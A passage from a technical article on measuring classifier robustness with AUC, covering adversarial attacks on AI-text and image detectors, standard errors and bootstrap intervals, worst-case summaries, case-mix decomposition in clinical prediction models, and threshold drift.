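The attack does the same proportional damage in every row, but the drop is more than six times as large at an AUC of 0.921 as at 0.55. Above 0.921 the bias reverses, and better classifiers have smaller drops.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images by gradual steps, found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy than smaller ones. But the larger classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary images. After a statistical correction for this difference, size no longer helped. In one family of models, the corrected correlation between size and accuracy on altered images was −0.36.

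Wang and colleagues ranked detectors of machine-written text by relative AUC, which is the attacked AUC as a percentage of the clean one, and their ranking makes a weak detector look robust. A low-compute version of DetectGPT with a clean AUC of 0.687 kept 80% of it on average, while a more thorough version with a clean AUC of 0.852 kept 63%. Multiplying each clean AUC by the percentage kept gives average attacked AUCs of about 0.55 and 0.54. The two versions were almost equally bad under attack, and most of the gap in the ranking came from their clean AUCs. The low-compute version did better against some attacks, however, such as typos, where its AUC was 0.43 and the thorough version's was 0.27.

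Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed an influential correction for the baseline. They used accuracy, but the reasoning also applies to AUC. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To judge whether 14 points is a large drop for a model that started at 90%, one needs to know how much accuracy such models usually lose.

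Taori and colleagues therefore tested 204 image classifiers. Among the 78 that had no special training for robustness, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected one almost perfectly. They fitted a line β to these ordinary models, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and defined

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(standard accuracy)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, whatever the size of its drop. Suppose the table above gives the line for AUC. A detector that goes from 0.75 to 0.71 is then 0.078 above the expected 0.632, and one that goes from 0.99 to 0.95 is 0.072 above the expected 0.878. A detector that goes from 0.55 to 0.53 has the smallest drop of the three, but its effective robustness is only 0.005.

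A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial examples were, on average, 6.7 points above the line on a test of consistency across video frames. But among models with one common architecture, robustness training of various kinds lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. The training reduced standard accuracy so much that being above the line didn't make up for it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy under shift with the special training minus accuracy under shift without it. They recommend only training methods that improve both effective and relative robustness.

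The correction also depends on the form of the line and on which ordinary models it is fitted to. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained image classifiers for different lengths of time and first measured robustness as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This ratio rose with training time, with a correlation of 0.98. When Ponnock instead measured robustness as distance from a fitted line, the correlation with training time became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on the models used for the line. The longer-trained models were more accurate under shift, but by less than their gains in clean accuracy predicted. A fitted line is most useful when there are many comparable classifiers to fit it to, and there are rarely that many detectors of machine-written text or jailbreaks.

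AUCs are more useful than drops for choosing between two versions of one classifier. Mavali and colleagues rebuilt the image detector UnivFD with two versions of a feature extractor trained to resist attacks.

| Detector | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | AUC drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.914 | 0.001 | 0.913 |
| UnivFD-R2 | 0.883 | 0.723 | 0.160 |
| UnivFD-R4 | 0.844 | 0.765 | 0.079 |

R4's AUC drops half as much as R2's, partly because it starts lower. The Software Engineering Institute suggests weighing how much such a defence helps under attack against how much it hurts when there is no attack. If a share q of the image batches that a detector receives are attacked, R2 has a higher average AUC than the original when q is above about 4%, and R4 overtakes R2 only when q is above 48%. An operator who expects one batch in ten to be attacked would therefore get the highest average AUC of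 the three from R2, despite its larger drop.

### Separating robustness from performance

In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that a robustness measure should not depend on task performance. They require that a model's robustness score not rise as the shift gets stronger, and that models differ in score only because they respond differently to the shift. Their example is a constant classifier, which gives the same output for every input. No shift can change its output, so in their view it is as robust as a perfect classifier, although its accuracy is much lower.

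Posterior Agreement compares a model's probabilities on a test set with its probabilities on a shifted version of that set, without using labels. An adjustable setting makes both sets of probabilities sharper or flatter. Very flat probabilities carry little information, and very sharp ones exaggerate small differences. The measure uses the setting at which the two sets of probabilities agree best.

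The AUC drop gives the right result for the constant classifier. All its pairs are ties, so its AUC is 0.5 on both sets and its drop is zero, the same as for a perfect classifier. But a classifier that outputs random numbers also has an AUC of about 0.5 on both sets, so its drop is about zero even though its outputs change completely. Unlike the drop, Posterior Agreement distinguishes the random classifier from the constant one. The drop also depends on the clean AUC, as halving d showed, which violates the second requirement.

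The drop also fails the first requirement. Wang and colleagues found that some detectors got worse and then better again as an attack changed more of the text. This may not be a fault in the measure, though. If heavier paraphrasing leaves a more recognisable trace, machine-written text has become easier to detect, and a measure that could not improve would hide this. Posterior Agreement doesn't use labels, so it cannot distinguish a changed prediction that corrects a mistake from one that introduces a mistake. It can supplement the two AUCs by measuring how consistent a model is, but someone choosing a detector still needs to know how often it ranks pairs correctly.

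### When AUC falls below 0.5

Mavali and colleagues attacked each detector without using its internals, by designing the alterations on other detectors and testing whether the altered images also fooled the target. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They altered generated images to look real and real images to look generated. The table shows three of the results for one collection of images. The last column is for attacked images that the researchers then blurred, shrank, compressed and overlaid with noise, to imitate severe quality loss on social media.

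| Detector | Attack designed on | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Attacked and degraded AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | DRCT-CLIP | 0.959 | 0.159 | 0.622 |
| DRCT-CLIP | UnivFD | 0.973 | 0.087 | 0.608 |
| Corvi | The three other detectors | 1.000 | 0.144 | 0.437 |

UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP both use features from the image model CLIP, which helps explain why an attack on one works so well on the other. The figures for Corvi should be read with some caution, because the paper's summary table gives an average of 0.00 for this attack, while its results for the separate collections imply 0.06.

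An AUC of 0.087 means that real images outscore generated ones in 91% of pairs. The attack has reversed the ranking, but the scores still separate the two classes. Multiplying all of DRCT-CLIP's scores by −1 would raise its AUC on the attacked images to 0.913. An equivalent attack on the simulated detector moves the mean of the positives from 2 to −2, which leaves the classes as far apart as before but lowers the AUC to 0.079.

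Reversing the scores is not a practical defence, because it would reduce DRCT-CLIP's AUC on clean images to 0.027, and an operator doesn't know which images have been attacked. An evaluator should therefore report an AUC below 0.5 without reversing it. Some statistical software chooses the direction of the scores automatically, which would turn 0.087 into 0.913 and make a severe attack look almost harmless. When the AUC is below 0.5, the share of above-chance AUC lost exceeds 100% (187% for DRCT-CLIP) and d is negative, but neither result is an error.

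A one-sided evaluation can also make a detector appear to rank the classes backwards. Under the invisible-character attack, Shill and Nandi's RoBERTa detector had a one-sided AUC of 0.02 but a two-sided AUC of 0.47. The detector gave low scores to any text with invisible characters and did no better than chance at telling the classes apart among such texts.

Degrading the attacked images weakened the attack and raised DRCT-CLIP's AUC from 0.087 to 0.608, as the last column of the image table shows. But degradation also lowers AUC when there is no attack. Averaged over three collections of images, DRCT-CLIP had an AUC of 0.877 on clean images, 0.738 on degraded ones and 0.591 on images that were both attacked and degraded. The drop from clean images is 0.286, but almost half of this, 0.139, would have occurred without any attack. The degraded images are therefore the right baseline for measuring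 the effect of the attack, which gives a drop of 0.147.

### The margin of error for two separate test sets

A different sample of test examples would have given a different AUC. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error, which measures how much an AUC typically varies from one sample to another. For n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ n₋)

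Here Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. They appear in the formula because pairs that share an example are not independent. Both can be estimated from the scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that the following approximations work well for many shapes of distribution:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

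Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.92 on a clean set and 0.88 on a set from another hospital, and each set has 100 positives and 100 negatives. For the clean set, Q₁ is 0.852, Q₂ is 0.882 and the standard error is 0.020. The standard error for the other set is 0.025. Treating the 10,000 pairs in the clean set as independent would give a standard error of 0.003, which is about seven times too small.

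Because the two sets contain different patients, their errors are independent and the squares add up:

SE of the drop = √(0.020² + 0.025²) = 0.032

The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.04 ± 0.06, or about −0.02 to 0.10. The data are compatible with no drop and with a drop more than twice the estimate.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the interval takes four times as many examples. By Hanley and McNeil's method, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 440 positives and 440 negatives in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 0.92 to 0.88. Detecting a drop of the same size takes about 170 of each from 0.99 to 0.95, and about 1,000 of each from 0.75 to 0.71. So a weak classifier can also look robust because the test sets were too small to detect its drop.

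A small test can be enough to detect a large drop, but not to measure it precisely. Mavali and colleagues could test HIVE, a commercial detector of generated images, on only 100 images from each of two collections. On one collection, its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.794. If half of those images were real, the formula for separate sets gives an interval of about 0.09 to 0.28 for the drop. The interval is wide, but all of it is above zero, so HIVE was clearly vulnerable.

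The symmetric interval becomes unreliable when the AUC is close to 1. With 50 examples of each class and an AUC of 0.99, it runs from 0.97 to 1.01, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5, and they recommend an asymmetric interval when very few pairs are misranked. A clean AUC of exactly 1.000, like HIVE's on the other collection, does not mean that the margin of error is zero.

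### Using pairs to narrow the interval

When the attacked set contains altered copies of the clean examples, the two AUCs tend to err in the same direction. A sample with unusually easy positives will probably have a high AUC both before and after the attack, and subtracting one AUC from the other removes much of this error. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from a statistics software maker, warns that treating such AUCs as independent overstates the standard error and can hide a real difference. In the last example, if the two sets had been paired and their AUCs had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the drop would be 0.015 instead of 0.032. The interval would run from 0.01 to 0.07 and no longer include zero.

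The usual method for paired data comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. For each positive, it calculates the share of negatives that the positive outscores, first on the clean set and then on the attacked set. For the attack on the eight-example classifier, the shares are:

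| Clean score | Negatives outscored before | Negatives outscored after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |

The average fall is 0.1875, which is the AUC drop. The same calculation for each negative, using the share of positives that outscore it, gives falls of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, with the same average. The standard error comes from how much these falls vary:

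SE² = (variance of the positives' falls) / n₊ + (variance of the negatives' falls) / n₋ = 0.0156/4 + 0.0573/4 = 0.0182

The standard error is therefore 0.135. If the two sets had been independent, it would have been 0.222. Eight examples are far too few for a reliable interval, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for the relative drop, the worst case over several attacks and other quantities without a simple formula. It imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the test set:

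1. Draw source items at random from the positives, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Do the same for the negatives.
2. For each item drawn, take its clean score and its scores under every attack.
3. Calculate the clean AUC, the attacked AUCs and the drops.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the drops is the interval.

The evaluator should resample source items rather than individual scores. If a test contains eleven attacked versions of each of 720 documents, treating all 7,920 versions as independent could make the standard error up to 3.3 times too small. For medical images, the source item is usually the patient, who may have several scans. If the two sets have no items in common, the evaluator should resample each one separately. Shill and Nandi used 1,000 resamples, and Ponnock used 10,000. Ponnock also applied each resample to all the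 models, so that the comparisons between models were paired too.

The bootstrap has the same problem as the formula when the clean AUC is 1.000, because every resample will also have an AUC of 1.000. With many comparisons, some results will be significant by chance. If no attack had any effect, the 95% intervals for Shill and Nandi's 162 combinations would still show about 4 significant gains and 4 significant losses. Their 31 significant gains are far more than chance would produce, but any single marginal result in such a table is unreliable.

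These intervals cover only the choice of test examples, not the variation from retraining the classifier. Ponnock trained the same model three times, changing only the random starting point, and the ratios of shifted to clean accuracy were 0.437, 0.459 and 0.478. The bootstrap interval for each was about ±0.013. A developer who claims that a training method improves robustness therefore needs several training runs as well as a large test set.

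### Combining several attacks

Testing robustness against many attacks produces many drops, and a summary of them can obscure the largest. Suppose nine attacks have no effect on a detector and a tenth lowers its AUC from 0.92 to 0.50. The average drop is only 0.042, which looks minor, but the worst-case drop is 0.42, and any attacker who finds the tenth attack can use it every time. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a language model's safeguards) caught only 1% of the prompts from one of twelve attack families.

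 An average over all twelve families would have obscured the failure, so *Beyond AUROC* reports that family separately from the other eleven.

An average is better when nobody is choosing the alterations, as with typing errors or image compression. The Software Engineering Institute suggests weighting each alteration by its importance or likelihood. If the tenth alteration above affects one input in a thousand, weighting by likelihood will rightly give it little influence. When an adversary chooses the alterations, past frequency is a poor guide to the future, so the worst case is the safer summary.

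Wang and colleagues' leaderboard shows how averaging can affect results. They calculated relative AUC at every strength of every attack, averaged the results within each of four categories (editing, paraphrasing, prompting and interfering with the text during generation), and then averaged the categories. The table shows three of the detectors, all trained classifiers.

| Detector | Editing | Paraphrasing | Prompting | During generation | Average |
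|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAI | 108% | 98% | 82% | 95% | 96% |
| OpenAI, large | 58% | 98% | 105% | 107% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 104% | 81% | 99% | 64% | 87% |

The large OpenAI detector has a higher average than DeBERTa but a lower result in its worst category (58% against 64%). Its average is higher partly because the attacks in two categories raised its AUC. An attacker would avoid those attacks, so the gains do not offset the detector's weakness against editing. The leaderboard's top entry, a watermark that the language model builds into its text, averages 99%, but over only three categories, because some of the prompting attacks could not be applied to it.

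Another option is to pool the scores from all the attacks and calculate one AUC. If the attacks alter only the positives and each contributes the same number of them, the pooled AUC equals the average of the separate AUCs. If they alter both classes, the results can differ, because pooling also compares positives from one attack with negatives from another. Suppose nine attacks leave the simulated detector's scores unchanged and a tenth raises the scores of both classes by 3 points. Every attack has an AUC of 0.921 and a drop of zero, but the pooled AUC is 0.867 because negatives altered by the tenth attack outscore most of the positives from the other nine. Pooling is the better summary for a system that will receive all these inputs together and rank them on one scale.

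The worst-case drop is biased upward, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large. If ten attacks had no effect and their measured drops had independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.015, the largest measured drop would still average about 0.023. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the source items to find the most damaging attack and the other half to measure its drop.

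## Telling a failing classifier from a harder test population

When a classifier is used at another hospital or in a later year, the clean and shifted sets contain different people. If the new people are harder to tell apart, AUC can fall even though the classifier works as well as before. Researchers call the distribution of easy and hard examples in a population its case mix.

Suppose a model divides 300 patients into three equal groups and predicts death rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The model is perfectly calibrated, so these are also the actual death rates. Of the 300 patients, 150 die (10, 50 and 90 from the three groups) and 150 survive (90, 50 and 10). That gives 22,500 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 17,100 pairs, and the two risks were equal in 4,300. With ties counting half, the AUC is 0.856.

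At a second hospital, the three groups have risks of 40%, 50% and 60%, and the model again predicts them exactly. Half the patients still die, so prevalence hasn't changed. But the patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 9,600 pairs and ties in 7,300, so AUC is 0.589, a drop of 0.267 that comes entirely from case mix.

The simulated detector can lose AUC in the same way. Suppose someone else settles the clear cases and passes on only examples with scores between 0 and 2. The detector's AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.779, although an example with a given score is as likely to be positive as before. An attack that moved the positives halfway towards the negatives lowered AUC by a similar amount, to 0.760. An evaluator who saw only the AUCs before and after the drop could not tell which of these had happened.

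For a calibrated model there is a formula that shows what AUC depends on. Take two random people with risks p and q, where p is higher. The chance that only the first is positive is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the second is positive is q(1 − p). The difference between these chances is p − q. Averaging over all pairs of people gives

AUC = ½ + D / (4μ(1 − μ))

where D is the average gap in risk between two random people and μ is the average risk. At both hospitals μ is ½, so the denominator is 1. D is 0.356 at the first hospital and 0.089 at the second, which gives the two AUCs above. A calibrated model can therefore have a high AUC only in a population whose members have very different predicted risks.

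### Splitting a drop into two parts

The formula uses predicted risks and no outcomes, so an evaluator can apply it to a new population before knowing who died. The result is the AUC that the model would have there if its predictions were right. van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, called this the model-based concordance. (Clinical papers usually call AUC the concordance or c-statistic.) They also proposed a calibrated version that does use outcomes. The calculation goes as follows:

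1. Run the unchanged model on everyone in the shifted set, using their covariates (age, test results and so on), and record the predicted probabilities.
2. Count each person as partly positive and partly negative. Someone with a predicted risk of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a positive and 0.1 of a negative.
3. Calculate AUC with these weights. This is the model-based concordance.
4. Fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. It gives an intercept and a slope. A slope of 1 means that risk rises with the model's score as steeply as the model assumes, and a slope below 1 means that it rises less steeply.
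5. Correct the predictions with this intercept and slope, and repeat steps 2 and 3. This is the calibrated model-based concordance.

The drop then splits into

part due to case mix = model-based concordance (clean) − model-based concordance (shifted)

part due to weakened effects = model-based concordance (shifted) − calibrated version (shifted)

"Weakened effects" means that the covariates predict the outcome less well than the model assumes. In large samples, the calibrated version is close to the ordinary AUC on the shifted set, and the model-based concordance on the clean set is close to the ordinary AUC on that set. Many studies therefore use the two ordinary AUCs instead.

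The table adds two hospitals where the model's predictions are wrong. The last three hospitals have the same AUC, a drop of 0.267 from the first.

| Hospital | Predicted risks | Actual risks | AUC | Model-based concordance | Due to case mix | Due to weakened effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 50, 90% | 10, 50, 90% | 0.856 | 0.856 | | |
| Second | 40, 50, 60% | 40, 50, 60% | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.267 | 0 |
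| Third | 30, 50, 70% | 40, 50, 60% | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.178 | 0.089 |
| Fourth | 10, 50, 90% | 40, 50, 60% | 0.589 | 0.856 | 0 | 0.267 |

Each hospital needs a different response. At the second, the model is as good as its covariates allow, so only new information about the patients could improve the ranking. At the fourth, the model predicts very different risks for patients whose actual risks are nearly the same, and doctors who trusted its predictions of 10% and 90% would make serious mistakes.

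### When AUC stays the same but the model has failed

Case mix can also hide a failure. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated models with a single predictor. In the development population, the predictor had a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 3, so each extra unit added 3 to the log-odds of the outcome. They tested the models in two other populations, 1,000 times each at several sample sizes. These are the median results for the largest samples.

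| Population | Spread of predictor | True coefficient | AUC | Model-based concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as development | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Narrower case mix | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wider case mix, weaker effect | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With the narrower case mix, AUC fell by 0.04 although the model was still correct. In the last population, the model was wrong but AUC stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. The patients there differed more from one another, which would have raised a correct model's AUC to 0.96, but the weaker effect lowered it by 0.04.

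Nieboer and colleagues evaluated a significance test that uses the AUC to assess whether a model can safely be used in a new population. Among large samples, the test flagged a problem in 39% of those with a narrower case mix, where nothing was wrong with the model, but in only 2% of those with a weaker effect. More data would not fix this, because the test cannot distinguish between these two causes of a lower AUC.

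They then used data from real patients with traumatic brain injury. From one trial they built a model that predicts death within six months from age, motor response and pupil reaction. Its AUC was 0.71 in that trial and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. The table splits the drop for six of those studies, using the ordinary AUCs. A negative number means that AUC rose, or that the change in question should have raised it.

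| Study | AUC | Model-based concordance | AUC drop | Due to case mix | Due to weakened effects | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| SKB | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
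| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.12 | 0.85 |

SLIN and SKB have the same AUC and the same drop, but for different reasons. In SLIN the patients were more alike, and the model did about as well as it could have. In SKB they were more varied, so AUC should have risen to 0.75, and the model fell 0.07 short. In HIT I the model also fell short, by 0.05, even though its AUC went up slightly. In APOE the covariates predicted death much better than in the original trial.

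The last column shows the AUC after Nieboer and colleagues fitted new coefficients to each study's own patients. In SAP, refitting recovered the whole drop in AUC, which suggests that the three covariates were still informative and only needed different weights. In PHARMOS, it recovered only 0.02 of the 0.06 drop, so the covariates were probably less informative there. The refitted AUCs are somewhat optimistic because each model was fitted and tested on the same patients. The original AUC of 0.71 has a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.74, so a part of the drop as small as 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to interpret with confidence.

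Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, extended the method from AUC to the whole ROC curve. They trained two models on one trial of patients with chronic lung disease and tested them on another. For the model that predicted all flare-ups, the curve expected from the new patients' predictions was close to the original curve, but the actual curve was lower, so they attributed the loss to the model rather than to case mix. For the model that predicted severe flare-ups, all three curves were close together.

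### Classifiers moved between hospitals

In 2018, Zech and colleagues made this kind of failure widely known with a study showing that pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. Few hospital studies report enough to tell whether a drop in AUC comes from a failing classifier or a harder test population.

van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, did so for another model of death after brain injury. They built it from 1,716 patients in 19 European hospitals, where its expected AUC was 0.85, and tested it on 3,135 patients in 36 hospitals outside Europe. The model-based concordance there was 0.83 and the calibrated version was 0.78. Case mix therefore explains 0.02 of the drop of 0.07, and errors in the model explain the other 0.05. These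 errors were not only weakened effects. The slope was 0.90, only a little below 1, but the intercept was 1.44, which means that patients outside Europe had about four times the odds of dying that the model gave an otherwise average patient. The calibrated version corrects both, and a shift in average risk can change AUC as well.

The 2019 study also addresses small hospitals, where a few patients can make an AUC look very good or very bad. Its method fits one regression to all the hospitals, with a separate intercept and slope for each, and pulls extreme estimates towards the average. In simulations with 40 hospitals of 200 patients, the typical error in a hospital's AUC was 0.047 for the ordinary calculation and 0.028 for the calibrated version. However, the calibrated version was somewhat biased at unusual hospitals. At the hospital with the lowest true AUC, 0.664, it was too high by 0.051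 on average.

A larger comparison also found that case mix explained the smaller part of the drop in AUC. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in their development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the AUC in the new data to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike. This is plausible because the new data came from clinical trials with strict entry criteria. Outside medicine, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that changes in the relationship between features and outcomes were the main cause of lost performance across many real shifts.

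Some recent validations report the slope but not the model-based concordance, so the drop in AUC can be split only roughly between the two causes. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for 180-day mortality*, published in 2026, tested a model of death after a heart attack in people with diabetes. Its AUC was 0.857 in the development data and 0.744 among 2,155 patients from another database, 26% of whom died. The slope in the second group was 0.527. If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.744 implies that the patients' actual log-odds had a standard deviation of about 1. The model's log-odds were spread about 1.9 times as widely, and correct predictions with that spread would have given an AUC of about 0.85. By this estimate, almost the whole drop of 0.113 comes from effects weaker than the model assumed. Some of those effects may never have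 been as strong as they looked, because an overfitted model also has a slope below 1 on new patients.

Other validations are too small to separate the two explanations. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, also from 2026, a model's AUC fell from 0.73 at one hospital to 0.65 at another, with a slope of 0.81. But only 29 of the second hospital's 127 patients returned to hospital with heart failure. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the margin of error on the 0.65 alone is about ±0.12, so the data do not establish that the model performed worse at the second hospital.

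*Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) reports that retraining a model for older intensive-care patients raised its AUC by 0.066 at a site in South Korea and by 0.076 at one in China. Retraining doesn't change who the patients are, so case mix cannot explain these gains. The original model ranked those patients less well than a locally retrained one could.

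A model's failure can be mistaken for an effect of case mix. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) tested a model of recovery after a brain haemorrhage in 14 studies. The model's AUC, corrected for overfitting, was 0.77. In the study IMASH, its AUC was 0.52, but its model-based concordance (the AUC expected in those patients if the model's predictions were correct) was 0.78. De Winkel and colleagues attribute this gap to case mix, but case mix cannot explain it because both figures describe the same patients. The gap shows that the model failed in IMASH, and the calibration slope of 0.10 is further evidence of this. In the study ISAT, case mix did explain most of the drop. The AUC there was 0.68 and the model-based concordance was 0.70, so case mix accounted for 0.07 of the drop of 0.09.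 Almost all the patients in ISAT had arrived in good condition (96%, against 80% across all the studies).

### Where the split breaks down

The method works only if the model's predictions are accurate as probabilities, at least on clean data. Suppose a model ranks the patients of the first hospital correctly but gives them risks of 1%, 50% and 99% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%. Its AUC is still 0.856, but its model-based concordance is 0.936, which is too high even before any shift. Many detectors of machine-written text or generated images produce raw scores that aren't meant as probabilities. An evaluator can convert them with a logistic regression on separate clean data, then check that the model-based concordance on the clean set is close to the ordinary AUC, because the split will be wrong if the two differ.

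A change in prevalence can also distort the calculation. If mortality at the first hospital falls from 50% to 20% and the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, AUC remains 0.856. The model-based concordance falls to 0.837, because the model still predicts the old risks. The split then shows a loss of 0.019 from case mix and an equal gain from stronger effects, though neither is real. Adjusting the predictions to the new prevalence before calculating the split removes both.

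The method describes each person only by the model's score, so it counts a change as case mix only if the change shows in the scores. Suppose the patients with a predicted risk of 50% are a mixture of mild cases with a risk of 30% and severe cases with a risk of 70%, which the model cannot tell apart. If another hospital receives only the mild cases, the model still predicts 50% but their actual risk is 30%. The method attributes the difference to an error in the model, even though mild and severe cases have the same risks as before and only the mixture has changed.

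Several methods therefore compare the covariates themselves. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, train a second model to predict which dataset a patient came from. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, the second model had an AUC of 0.56 on one new dataset, so the patients there were hard to distinguish from the original ones. It had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.68 on two others, where the patients were easier to distinguish. Good results on the first dataset show that the diagnostic model works on similar patients, but are weak evidence of how it would do on different ones.

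Such a model's predictions can also be used as weights. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) does this for credit-risk models, measuring performance with a statistic based on the largest gap between TPR and FPR. The paper reweights the old borrowers to resemble the new ones and recalculates performance. Any part of the drop that reweighting doesn't reproduce must come from something other than a change in the measured covariates.

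Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, instead group new patients by how similar they are to the original patients. They train a network to compress and reconstruct the original patients' data, and treat a new patient as unfamiliar if the network reconstructs their data badly. In Dutch data on deaths after a heart-valve procedure, some models that looked poor overall performed as expected on familiar patients, while others looked acceptable overall but did badly in some groups.

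Covariates can't account for a difference in severity that nobody recorded. And if the new hospital treats children and the old one treated only adults, the old data contain no evidence about how age affects a child's risk. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of a changed relation between features and outcome fails where two populations do not overlap.

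The size of each part can also depend on the order of the calculation. In an example by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, a model has an AUC of 0.740. Halving either the spread of its one predictor or the predictor's effect lowers the AUC to 0.641, and halving both lowers it to 0.584. The standard method changes case mix first, so it attributes 0.099 of the drop to case mix and 0.057 to the weaker effect. Changing the effect first would reverse the two numbers. Either order is valid, but an evaluator comparing several hospitals should use the same one for all of them.

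### Why paired attacks avoid the problem

Pairing each attacked item with its clean original removes the need to adjust for case mix, because both sets then start with the same cases. Pairing also works for classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. Hospitals can sometimes do the same by scanning one group of patients on two machines, which isolates the effect of the machine.

The advantage disappears if the evaluator discards items after the attack. Keeping only the texts that still read well, or only the images on which the attack succeeded, gives the attacked set a different case mix from the clean set. The evaluator can correct this by removing the same items from the clean set and recalculating its AUC.

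Pairing also doesn't make drops comparable between test sets. The size of a drop depends on the clean AUC, which in turn depends on how hard the test examples are. Two papers may therefore report different drops for the same attack on the same detector because one test set was easier.

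## Checking whether the old threshold still works

An operator usually sets a classifier's threshold once, on clean data. A new camera, hospital or editing program can then raise or lower every score by the same amount. The AUC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags a different share of each class.

In the simulated detector, the threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.33, which catches 37% of positives. Suppose every score rises by 1, so that the negatives follow N(1,1) and the positives N(3,1). At the old threshold,

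FPR = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1) = 9.2%

TPR = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 3) = 75%

The detector catches twice as many positives but raises nine times as many false alarms. If every score falls by 1 instead, the TPR drops from 37% to 9%. The AUC drop is zero in both cases. A fall in scores is harder to notice than a rise, because the operator just sees fewer alarms.

### Carrying the threshold over, then refitting it

To find such failures, an evaluator tries two thresholds on the shifted data, one carried over from clean data and one refitted to the shifted data.

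1. Choose a target FPR, and set the threshold on clean negatives that played no part in building the classifier.
2. Freeze the threshold, and measure FPR and TPR on separate clean data.
3. Apply the frozen threshold to the shifted set, and report the realised FPR and TPR.
4. Find the threshold that gives the target FPR on the shifted set, and report the TPR there.

If the refitted TPR is lower than the clean TPR, the classifier's ranking has worsened, and no new threshold can restore the clean TPR at that FPR. Any difference between the carried-over and refitted results comes from a misplaced threshold. The table shows these comparisons for five versions of the simulated detector, with a target FPR of 1%.

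| Change in scores | AUC | Carried-over FPR | Carried-over TPR | Refitted TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% | 37% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% | 37% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.921 | 0.04% | 9% | 37% |
| Positives fall by 1 | 0.760 | 1.0% | 9% | 9% |
| Negatives rise by 1 | 0.760 | 9.2% | 37% | 9% |

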